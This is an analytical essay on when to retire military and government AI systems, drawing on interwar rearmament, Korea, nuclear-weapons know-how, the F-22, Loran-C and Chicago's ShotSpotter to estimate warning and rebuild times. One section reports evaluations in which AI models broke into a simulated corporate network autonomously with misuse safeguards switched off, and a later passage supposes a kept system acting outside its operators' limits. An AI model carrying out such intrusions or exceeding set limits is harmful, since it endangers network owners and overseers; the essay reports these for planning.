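Some people pressed harder for rearmament. Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) notes that in July 1936 Churchill, who had designed the rolling rule, suggested giving up to 30% of industrial capacity to arms. But caution had wide support. Gibbs argues in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament policy, that appeasement came from a national attitude and that the chiefs of staff substantially agreed with it. Warning is of little use to a government that does not want to act on it, which is why the test includes decision delay.

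The rule seemed to have left Britain badly prepared for war in September 1939. Germany had built 3,890 armoured vehicles and Britain 146, and the first British divisions in France were short of ammunition, spare parts and radios. However, *Interwar* disputes the popular belief that Britain had disarmed. Defence spending was 2.9% of national output in 1927/8 and never fell below 2.7% in the years that followed. In 1928, by a French estimate, Germany was spending barely 28% as much as Britain. In the first half of 1940 Britain and France together built 1,412 tanks to Germany's 558. The historian John Ferris has also shown that the rule had little influence on the armed services before 1924, so it can't explain the steep cuts that followed the First World War.

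The rule was partly responsible for the weakness of the army, which by 1931 could mobilise only two infantry divisions and two cavalry brigades at the start of a war. But much of the shortfall in 1939 came from the slow response after 1932. The cabinet secretary took this view in December 1938, when he found little wrong with the scale of the preparations but wished they had started a year earlier.

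Waiting also had a benefit. In 1934 and 1935 the Air Staff did not want large numbers of aircraft that would soon be obsolete, because designers were still working on the Spitfire and the Wellington. Churchill had meant the rolling rule to hold back mass production while leaving the services free to develop new ideas. The arms industry shrank in these years but also modernised, and *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments* finds that it kept "a comparatively efficient nucleus for emergency expansion". The lesson applies well to AI, because models go out of date much faster than aircraft did. An organisation that stops running a system at full scale but keeps a small team experimenting with new ones loses less capability than the size of the cut suggests.

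### Demobilisation after 1945 and the first battles in Korea

The United States cut more deeply after the Second World War. Its army shrank from more than eight million people in 1945 to fewer than 700,000 by the middle of 1947 and just under 600,000 in June 1950. The army was still large by American peacetime standards, but most of its equipment dated from the war and much of it had worn out. American planners were preparing mainly for a war with the Soviet Union. They expected the atomic bomb to deter or blunt an attack, and thought they would have time to mobilise for a long conflict, as they had after 1941.

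North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Ten days later Task Force Smith, about 540 American soldiers rushed over from occupation duty in Japan, met a column of North Korean tanks near Osan. Most of their anti-tank weapons could not stop the tanks, and the force broke after several hours. Other units of the same division lost a series of battles over the next two weeks. Ten days was too short for any rebuilding programme, so the defence depended on the troops and weapons already in Japan.

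Writers disagree about how far demobilisation was to blame. T. R. Fehrenbach's *This Kind of War*, a 1963 book that American officers still read, says that Smith's men had "neither arms nor training" and that stingy budgets made defeat inevitable. But Modern War Institute's *Task Force Smith and the Problem with Readiness* points out that the battalion had earned the highest score of any unit in Japan on its tactical test in March 1950. Other military writers think the division had enough equipment to delay the North Koreans and blame the way its commanders used it. Korean War Educator's *Brief Facts* attributes the decision to send such a weak force to domestic political pressure.

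These explanations can be combined. In *“Come As You Are” War*, the army historians Crane, Lynch and colleagues conclude that the lack of readiness extended well beyond one battalion. The cuts left the army with few good options, and poor decisions in July 1950 made the outcome worse. Smith's battalion had scored well in an exercise, but the score did not predict how it would do against the enemy it met. Similarly, passing a monthly check on working without AI does not show that analysts could keep up in a war.

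The United States recovered because it had kept divisions in Japan, ships, aircraft and stocks of wartime equipment. These helped hold a perimeter around the port of Pusan through the summer, and a landing at Inchon in September turned the campaign around. It also helped that the defenders could retreat down the peninsula while reinforcements arrived. Defenders of a computer network often have nowhere to retreat, and an attacker can take the important data on the first day.

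### The reconstitution strategy of the early 1990s

At the end of the Cold War, the US government deliberately applied something very close to the warning-time test. In a speech at Aspen, Colorado, on 2 August 1990, President George H. W. Bush proposed an active force 25% smaller by 1995. He argued that by the mid-1990s the Soviet Union would need so long to return to Cold War levels of confrontation that the United States could rely partly on raising wholly new forces. The National Military Strategy of January 1992 made this "reconstitution" one of its four foundations, alongside deterrence, forward presence and crisis response.

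Iraq invaded Kuwait on the day of the speech. The strategy reserved reconstitution for a threat on the Soviet scale and relied on existing forces for regional crises, so the invasion did not refute it. But the invasion showed that a single estimate of warning time cannot cover every danger. A superpower rebuilding its army has to recruit, build and train for years in view of satellites, while a regional power with an army already on the border can attack within days.

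The large-scale plan was never tested. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, no rival of that size appeared in the following decade, and the Pentagon's 1993 Bottom-Up Review planned for two regional wars instead. The judgement that the threat had gone was therefore right, at least for the 1990s, but this is little evidence of whether the United States could have rebuilt in time. The shrinking of the nuclear weapons industry, which Ford criticises, gives some reason to doubt it. Rebuilding depends on factories, suppliers and people, which are tempting to cut when nobody expects to need them.

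Some soldiers never trusted the idea of long warning. In 1992 General Gordon Sullivan, the army's chief of staff, published the essay "No More Task Force Smiths", which used the Korean War to argue against cutting the army too fast. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, objects that the emphasis on Task Force Smith, one badly prepared battalion, distracted from other weaknesses that could undermine a war effort even with fully trained combat units. For an AI capability, the equivalent mistake would be to maintain the model perfectly but lose the secure computers or the support contracts.

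### What the cuts freed, and why some threats outlive their causes

Keeping wartime forces would have cost a great deal, although these histories are usually told as warnings against cutting. Britain spent £974 million on its army in 1918/19 and £45 million in 1922/3. American military spending fell from more than a third of national output in 1945 to less than 4% in 1948. Around ten million people left the American forces, and unemployment stayed near 4% because civilian employers took most of them on. If Britain had paid for a mass army from 1919 until its next war with Germany in 1939, it would have had fewer houses, fewer exports and higher taxes, and much of the equipment would have been useless by then.

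A drawdown can therefore be right when it happens but become dangerous later if nobody revises it. Retiring an AI capability frees fewer people than shrinking an army does, but it can free scarce secure computers. An idle system may be taking up capacity on a protected network that a useful one needs.

Organisations also have reasons to see threats that aren't there. The Modern War Institute notes that the US Army constantly cites Task Force Smith to justify "readiness", which requires big budgets. According to *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025), commentators repeatedly warn that America will fall behind in some new technology, and the Pentagon then reorganises around it too early. In the 1950s the army reorganised each division into five "battle groups" to fight on a nuclear battlefield. The change took nearly a decade, and the units proved too small for sustained combat. Future Combat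 Systems, a later programme of automated and unmanned formations, cost tens of billions of dollars before the army cancelled it.

Plummer, a former defence official, argues against reorganising the armed forces around AI, which is a different decision from retiring a system they already use. His examples are still relevant, because a military that adopts technology out of fear will see the same fear as a good reason never to give it up. The warning-time test can make this worse, because anyone who wants to keep a system can claim that rebuilding it would take years and that there would be only days of warning. No drawdown would pass the test on those figures. Both figures need evidence, preferably from people whose budgets do not depend on the result.

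### What AI does to warning time

Recent evidence suggests that warning of AI-assisted attacks on computer networks would be short. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network on which it tests how well AI models can attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April the Claude Mythos Preview model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

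The two results came less than eight months apart. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI, which built the test, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The conditions favoured the models, though. AISI switched off their safeguards against misuse, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of what such a model can do if misused, but it does not show how often an attacker would succeed against a company with active defenders.

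On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software originally meant for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

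In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of fundamental change in cyber attack and defence, adding that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The rise that the NCSC later reported began about three months after that warning. Yet *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The two November statements concern slightly different things, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a change in attackers' behaviour can be under way for weeks before the agency responsible for spotting it is ready to announce it.

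The official estimate is longer for the most serious attacks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. If the attacks came at the end of that period, an 18-month rebuild would be finished in time only if the decision to start it took no more than six months, and "within" allows for a much earlier date. The agency was also calling for urgent investment, so a reader worried about inflated threats may want to give its forecasts less weight than its account of attacks that had already happened.

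AI takes away some of the signs that used to give warning. In the 1930s foreign observers could estimate German budgets and watch factories, but a group that rents a model and downloads attack software has no factory to watch. AI companies also keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. That is understandable, but an outside government has to estimate its warning time from the conclusions alone.

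Other warning signs are better than any available in the 1930s. AISI tests new models and publishes the results, so a defender can learn what the best tools can do before most attackers are using them. The attacks of autumn 2026 were also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that this may change if the makers of attack software start to care about stealth. The NCSC's review of the year, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want. An operator who knows which groups want to attack it, and why, therefore has some information that does not go out of date with each new model.

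### Eighteen months at the present pace

METR also measures the general pace of AI progress, using a measure it calls the time horizon. Researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each one takes a skilled person. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model finishes them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

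If an operator retired a capability and later had to repeat the Pentagon's whole path to permission to operate, at its full 18 months, then

18 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32.

A model with a one-hour horizon at the start of the rebuild would have successors with a 32-hour horizon by the end. Replacing Claude took just over seven months, enough time for about two doublings, or a fourfold increase in the horizon.

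The factor of 32 depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, which gives a factor of about six over 18 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is almost exactly a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no slowdown yet. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change in either direction would give a factor of roughly 23 to 47 over 18 months, because the error compounds with each doubling.

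None of this measures attackers, because the tasks are mostly software work with no opponent. An intruder who gets caught on the first mistake may need to succeed far more than half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that performance drops substantially when researchers judge the whole piece of work and not only whether it passes automatic checks. A horizon 32 times as long doesn't make a model 32 times as capable either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

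Defenders get better models too, so the balance between attackers and defenders may shift far less than the time horizon does. David Chismon, an NCSC official, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The number of attacks also depends on money, motives and the state of the target's defences, which time horizons don't measure.

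The arithmetic does illustrate how quickly a threat assessment goes out of date. An operator who decides today to rebuild will probably write the requirement around today's attackers, but the finished system will face tools five doublings further on. Britain had this problem with its air force. The programme the Cabinet approved in February 1936 was only just sufficient to meet the German threat as it looked at the start of that year, and Germany went on building. For a fast-moving threat, rebuild time has to mean the time needed to get a capability that works against the attackers it will face once finished, which an exact copy of the retired system may not do.

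Forecasters who follow the field closely also have trouble keeping up. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making predictions on 14 January about AI progress over the whole of 2026 and finding by the following month that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. An estimate of warning time that depends on such forecasts should expire after a few months unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence. The rolling Ten Year Rule, by contrast, stayed in force until somebody cancelled it.

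The test will give different answers for different systems in the same organisation. If an AI tool sorts satellite images of a rival's shipyards, the threat it monitors still takes years to build, so taking 18 months to rebuild the tool may be acceptable as long as somebody else keeps watching the shipyards. For a tool that defends networks against AI-assisted intruders, the events of 2026 suggest planning on a few months' warning at most. An operator could safely switch off such a tool only if it could decide to restore it and have an up-to-date version working within that time.

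## Estimating how long rebuilding would take and what it would cost

An operator can estimate the rebuild time before switching anything off, using the same method as a builder scheduling a house. The steps are to list the parts that would need replacing, put a time on each, note which have to wait for others, and add up the times along every chain. The longest chain gives the answer:

rebuild time = total time along the longest chain of steps that must follow one another

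Suppose, with invented figures, that a headquarters has scrapped an AI tool for sorting intelligence reports and now wants it back. Signing a new contract takes three months, obtaining secure computers another four, and installing a model and connecting it to other software two more. Accreditation then takes eight months and training the users two, for a total of 19 months. Meanwhile, the headquarters needs five months to hire analysts, who need three more to write test cases. The accreditors will not start without the test cases, so this chain takes 5 + 3 + 8 + 2 = 18 months.

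The tool therefore takes 19 months to restore, although no single step takes longer than eight. The headquarters can also use the chains to see what would have been worth keeping. Keeping its computers, which take four months to replace, would have saved only one month, because the first chain would fall to 15 months but the hiring chain would still take 18. Halving the accreditation time would save four months because it would shorten both chains.

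The arithmetic is easy, but people tend to guess the individual times too low, especially for know-how, which nobody has put on a list.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define it as knowledge that can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Tacit knowledge is the rest, such as how to ride a bicycle, and people pass it on by working alongside each other. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that building a bomb depends on both. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost when they died, even though the textbooks survived. A later generation would have to reinvent much of it, so in a qualified sense the weapons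 would have been "uninvented".

Much of the evidence comes from the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines*, most of the physics was in place by 1943. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them doing practical jobs such as purifying metal and casting explosives.

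Copying the atomic bomb was no quicker than developing it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945, but Soviet designers still needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, as Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war was a huge task in itself. Iraq provides somewhat better evidence. It bought much of the equipment it wanted, but it was short of skilled people, and by 1991 it had drawn up at least five bomb designs without settling on one.

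MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them relied on computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these did not replace judgement. One recalled that during the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their calculations more, and "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". An organisation that brings back an AI tool after its experienced users have left should expect newer staff to trust its output more readily than those users did.

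The two sociologists qualified their claim. Knowing that a task is possible makes it easier the second time, and related industries preserve some of the skills, as civil nuclear power does for bomb-making. A crude version may also need far less skill than the original. The sociologists were considering a break of about two generations, much longer than most AI drawdowns would last.

Later work by Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke revises the idea that know-how is either kept or lost. In their account, summarised in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023), the American laboratories spent heavily after the last US nuclear test in 1992 to reorganise their knowledge around computer simulation and new experimental facilities. Sims and Henke call this "repair", and they argue that such knowledge always needs repair and revision to keep it from eroding. An organisation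 can therefore stop a practice and still keep much of the knowledge if it pays people to go on using it in another form. The new form may not be as good. Critics of the American programme doubted that simulation could replace what designers had learned from explosions.

### Weak and strong decline

Ritchie, who studies nuclear politics at the University of York, borrows a distinction from the technology scholar Zahar Koretsky that helps with the estimate. In weak decline, people no longer use or make a technology, but its equipment, skills and organisations remain, and reversing the decline can be straightforward. In strong decline, those elements are gone or so disconnected that they are hard to recombine, and the technology can return, but only with great difficulty.

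The US nuclear weapons complex lost some of its ability to design and produce warheads in the 1990s, though nobody had ordered this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest, and officers saw little future in a nuclear career. The laboratories struggled to recruit, and their staff had few chances to practise the full range of design and production skills. Safety and environmental problems closed plants. After the Rocky Flats plant shut, the United States had to stop making one type of submarine warhead, and officials estimated that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Another site stopped processing uranium in 1994 because of safety violations and did not restart until late in the decade.

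Ritchie calls this a gradual unmaking, which the government noticed and then spent heavily to reverse. He wants to show that nuclear disarmament could last, so he has a reason to stress how easily such a complex decays. But the people who warned of the same decay at the time wanted to keep the weapons.

Nuclear testing is a more worrying case for anyone planning a reserve, because the government tried to preserve a way back. A 1993 presidential directive required the Energy Department to be able to carry out an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision to do so. The department kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a roster of retired experts. But a 2021 study at Johns Hopkins University concluded that the department would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired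 Los Alamos official quoted in the study, said that there was "essentially no test readiness" and that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

Laboratory veterans have some reason to stress how rare their skills are, and nobody can settle the question without a test. Still, the requirement had by then been in force for almost three decades, and the plan behind it had come to depend on people who were retiring. A rebuild time written into a plan needs rechecking every few years.

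### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The W76, an American submarine-launched warhead, does not work without a secret material called Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, made Fogbank in the 1980s and had to make it again from 2000 to refurbish the W76. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process, that almost all the staff who knew it had since retired or left, and that workers had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant.

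NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan. It would build a new factory by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. It would practise in the pilot plant during construction and consider a substitute material.

None of these precautions worked as intended. The factory opened about a year late, partly because its schedule was unrealistic and partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the building work and could not settle the dispute. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, and then its funding went to other warheads until 2004. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency had warned against this assumption in its review of an earlier warhead.

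In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million. Fixing Fogbank production took $22 million of that, and developing the substitute after all took $23 million. The other $24 million, slightly more than the repair cost, kept the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited for the material.

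People often cite Fogbank as proof that losing expertise is dangerous. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours cutting nuclear arsenals, replies that the GAO report describes bad management. The report supports both readings. The agency needed two years to relearn the process only because the knowledge had been lost, but GAO found that the factory's one-year delay matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Better managers might have relearned the process on time, but a planner should probably assume average managers because rebuilds tend to happen in a hurry.

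The same report describes how NNSA, while refurbishing the B61 bomb, spent $11 million trying to develop a new plastic component to meet an outdated requirement. Tests had shown that the old plastic failed under certain conditions, but those conditions came from requirements written in the 1960s, and the armed forces no longer used the bomb that way. Nobody told NNSA this for two years, and changing the requirement took two more. NNSA then took the old plastic from other B61 bombs it was dismantling. Anyone restoring an AI system should likewise ask what today's users need before reproducing what the old one did.

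### The F-22's tools

The United States stopped building the F-22 fighter after 187 aircraft, and the Air Force stored the main production tools in a depot in California. *Ending F-22A Production* (Younossi, Brancato and colleagues, 2010) had warned that closing the line without preserving its main elements would make a restart expensive and difficult. The following year RAND, the research organisation behind that study, estimated the cost of storing the roughly 9,800 tools that only a restarted production line would need. Packing them into shipping containers would cost $17 million once, and keeping them there would cost $150,000 a year.

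RAND also estimated what it would cost to get ready to build again after a gap of at least two and a half years, with a further lead time of at least two years:

| Preparing to restart F-22 production | Cost, $ million (2010 prices) |
|---|---|
| Approving parts and suppliers again | 133.5 |
| Unpacking, checking and aligning tools | 74.0 |
| Hiring and training staff | 70.3 |
| Planning and administration | 18.6 |
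| Re-establishing factory space | 10.7 |
| Total | 307.1 |

The largest cost is proving again that suppliers can make parts to the required standard, the industrial counterpart of accreditation. RAND considered the total very uncertain and estimated it at $116 million to $507 million.

RAND calculated that 75 more aircraft would have cost $13.7 billion if production had never stopped, and $17.4 billion after a restart. The difference of $3.7 billion is about twelve times the cost of the preparations, and arises mainly because new workers are slower and a restarted line builds only a few aircraft a year at first. Based on earlier restarts of other aircraft, RAND assumed that the length of the gap makes little difference to the extra cost. If that is right, a production line loses most of the benefit of experience soon after it stops.

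The Air Force studied an F-22 restart again for Congress, which received a classified report in 2017. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018) obtained the report and published its figures in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*. About 95% of the tooling had survived, and refurbishing it would cost $228 million. But restarting production would take five years and cost $9.87 billion, excluding the aircraft themselves. More than half of that, $5.77 billion, was for redesigning four subsystems, including the radar and the engine, which nobody made any more. The factory space was gone or in use for other aircraft. Heather Wilson, then Air Force secretary, called a restart "very expensive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

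The estimate for getting started had grown about 32-fold in six years, but the two figures cover different things. RAND's cost of preparation included no large redesign, and the Air Force was planning for 194 aircraft instead of 75. One of the four subsystems was a placeholder in case something else needed replacing. The Air Force also worried that a new F-22 programme would take money from the F-35, its newer fighter, and Rogoway and Trevithick suspect that it had decided on the answer in advance. Even without the redesign, getting started would cost about $4.1 billion, of which the stored tools account for less than 6%. The Air Force had kept the tools, which were easy to preserve, but the suppliers and the electronics had changed.

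Both cases also show how unreliable a cost estimate can be. GAO found that NNSA's estimate for the whole W76 programme rose from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion and then fell to $2.7 billion in successive years, because the agency kept changing both the number of warheads and its rules on overheads. An estimate for an AI system should therefore state what it includes, such as secure computers, staff salaries and the cost of doing the work by hand during the rebuild.

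### Loran-C

Loran-C was a network of land-based radio transmitters that gave ships and aircraft their position and supplied an accurate time signal. GPS made it look redundant. The US Coast Guard turned off the American signal on 8 February 2010, and the government expected to save $190 million over five years. An independent panel led by Bradford Parkinson, one of the creators of GPS, had recommended that the government modernise the network as a backup, since satellite signals are weak and easy to jam.

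In 2014, after the Coast Guard had demolished some of the masts, Congress told it to stop dismantling the stations until officials had decided whether a GPS backup would need them. A law of December 2018 then gave the Department of Transportation two years to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing, provided Congress supplied the money, but there was still no such backup when the two years ended.

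The main obstacle was that no agency had both the duty to provide a backup and the money for it. Engineers still knew how to build such transmitters, so lost knowledge did not cause the delay. Reviving a closed programme means justifying its funding again, decades after it was first approved. GPS did not suffer a long national outage in those years, so the closure saved money and any harm from it remains hypothetical. But a backup is most valuable when the main system fails, and a country that waits until then to start rebuilding will go years without one.

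### The parts of a stored AI system

The same method works for an AI capability, with one row for each part. "Evaluation sets" are test cases with known answers that an operator uses to check a model. The 18-month figure for accreditation comes from the Pentagon's AI chief. The other times are rough estimates that an operator would need to replace with its own.

| Part | What happens while it is out of use | Time to rebuild |
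|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file keeps, but its accuracy falls: within months against fast-changing attackers, over years for slow-changing targets | Hours from a saved copy; weeks to months to retrain |
| Data feeds | Collection stops at once, and some of the missed data is gone for good | Weeks to months, plus time to gather enough new data |
| Evaluation sets | The cases keep but go out of date along with the weights | Weeks to months, with experts to supply the answers |
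| Software links | Any update to a connected program can break one | Days each with good records; months without |
| Accreditation | It lapses on its expiry date or after major changes | Months; up to 18 for the Pentagon's whole path to permission to operate |
| Staff | People leave, and unused skills can fade | Months to hire and train; years to gain experience |

In Ritchie's terms, a saved model on its own is in weak decline. The staff and the data can go into strong decline even if the file is unchanged. Organisations will be tempted to store only the weights, because that costs little, and then report that they have kept a way back, despite the risk illustrated by the Air Force's tools.

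An operator that rents its model may not have the weights to store, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time the operator needs it. The first row of the table then becomes the time to choose, test and approve a different model.

The rows also depend on one another. Experts have to write the new evaluation cases before accreditors can get the results they need, and users can't practise on the real system until it has permission to run. For most military systems, the longest sequence of dependent steps will probably involve staff and accreditation. A small company's internal tool may need no formal approval, in which case reconnecting the data could be the slowest step.

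### Why a stored model loses accuracy

Drift occurs when the inputs change, as when an army introduces new vehicles, or when the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. For example, logins from a particular cloud service might once have come almost entirely from employees, until attackers began renting machines there. The second kind of drift is harder to spot because the data looks normal.

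A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a stored detector catches 98% of the kinds of attack it learned from and 50% of newer kinds. If newer kinds make up 30% of attacks when the operator restores it, then

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 50% = 83.6%

The detector used to miss one attack in 50 and now misses about one in six, although the file hasn't changed. Attackers who notice which kinds of attack get through will use them more, which will raise the miss rate further.

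A model in daily use also becomes less accurate over time, but its users notice mistakes, and their corrections can be used to retrain it. Nobody collects these corrections while a model is in storage, so the operator has to gather recent examples with correct answers when bringing it back. Some tools also need a period of observation before they are useful. A program that flags unusual behaviour on a network first has to record normal behaviour, and if that requires a month of traffic, adding engineers will not shorten the wait.

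Old evaluation sets can hide the fact that a model has become outdated. If the operator tests a two-year-old model on two-year-old cases, it will get the same good score as before, because neither has changed. That score confirms that the file is intact, but not that the model will perform well now. A fair test needs cases based on current events, written by people who still understand the work.

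Drift matters less for jobs such as translating documents or summarising reports. Languages change slowly, so a model doing this work will lose little accuracy in a year. Its owner may replace it anyway because newer models are better. This leads to the main objection to worrying about rebuild time.

### Whether AI makes rebuilding cheap

AI is becoming cheaper so quickly that keeping an old system may look pointless. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost after 18 months is

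1 ÷ 13^1.5 ≈ 1/47

of what it was. Individual tests have moved even faster. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. On these figures, an organisation that deletes a model today could buy an equally capable one later for a small fraction of the price. The F-22 had no such advantage, since each new aircraft would have cost more than the old ones.

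AI is also getting better at rebuilding lost software. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) describes how hobbyists now use AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years for a single game. If AI can do this, it can probably repair many of the broken links between a stored AI system and the programs around it.

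This objection is strong for the model and the code. Storing old weights mainly to save the cost of retraining is a poor investment if a better model will soon be cheaper. The price of a replacement is seldom a good reason to keep old weights, but there are other good reasons, such as being able to investigate past decisions.

A hobbyist rebuilding a game, however, can compile the new code and compare the result with the original program, so the AI can tell when it has made a mistake. Many security tools lack such a check, but an operator can create a similar one by archiving the finished software with a sample of its past inputs and outputs. A match would still show only that the new version does what the old one did, which isn't enough for an intrusion detector because the attackers have changed.

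Epoch AI's figures also measure only the cost of running models, which is one part of the cost of rebuilding. If models account for a fifth of the total, even free models would cut it by only a fifth. The same limit applies to time. If AI could instantly install the model, connect the software and write the test cases for the headquarters described at the start of this section, the contract, computers, accreditation and training would still take 3 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 17 months, down from 19.

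For large organisations, institutions and people probably already determine how long rebuilding takes. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon seven months, even though rival models were available. An argument over safety rules delayed NNSA's work on Fogbank, and the backup for Loran-C stalled over money. Faster engineering would have helped the Pentagon and NNSA only a little, and the Loran-C backup hardly at all.

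AI may also speed up some of the institutional work. It can draft the security documents accreditors ask for, run more tests than a human team could, and coach new users. Nobody has yet published good figures on how much accreditation time this saves. The person who signs the approval also has to trust the tests, and may trust them less if an AI system wrote them.

A government can choose to shorten approvals, but not the time analysts need to gain experience. In 2017 the Energy Department said it could carry out a simple nuclear test in 6 to 10 months "with waivers and simplified processes", compared with 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one. The gap is due partly to the simpler test and partly to the relaxed rules. The armed forces could similarly waive some accreditation steps for an AI system, but they would be skipping checks when users were least able to catch errors. A useful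 estimate therefore gives rebuild times under both normal and emergency rules, and names the official who could authorise the emergency rules.

The best way to test either figure is to rehearse. NNSA learned from its work at the pilot plant that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of Fogbank, and GAO thought NNSA would have learned more if the work had continued as planned. A rehearsal costs much less for software. Once or twice a year, a small team can restore the saved system on an approved machine, connect it to current data, run newly written test cases and record how long each step takes. The team should include people who have never restored the system, since the experts who built it may not be available when it is needed.

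## When keeping the system is the greater risk

A long rebuild time is a good argument for keeping a capability, and the people who run it will usually make that argument well. But keeping a system also does harm, which owners overlook more easily because it seldom happens on a particular day. The system may fail, or act outside the limits its operators set. A government may turn it on its own people. Rivals may see it as a threat and arm against it. Its users and suppliers may also become unable or unwilling to give it up, even after it is no longer worth having.

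That reluctance to let a system go is a large part of the case for retirement. If an owner keeps a doubtful system for another year to learn more about it, removing it may become much harder in the meantime. If so, a system with an uncertain benefit should be retired early, while staff can still do the work without it.

### Chicago's gunshot detectors

A defence can harm the people it is meant to protect. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An AI agent that chooses its own steps can fail in more ways than a missile battery, because its operator can't list in advance everything it might do.

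Researchers have studied police systems in more detail than military ones. ShotSpotter uses street microphones and machine-learning software to detect sounds resembling gunfire and locate their source. A human reviewer checks each recording before the police receive the location. Chicago installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts in 2017 and 2018. In February 2024 the city announced that it would not renew the contract and would switch the sensors off on 22 September (City of Chicago, 2024).

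Type Investigations (2024) found that the system sent no alert for more than 20% of the shootings and reckless firearm discharges in its area between January 2023 and August 2024. The contract required it to detect 90% of gunfire, but this covered only outdoor, unsuppressed shots above a certain calibre, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable. Alerts also did harm. According to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), Chicago will pay $500,000 to settle a lawsuit by a man whom prosecutors charged with murder on the basis of an alert. The city agreed to pay another $90,000 over claims that police used alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby.

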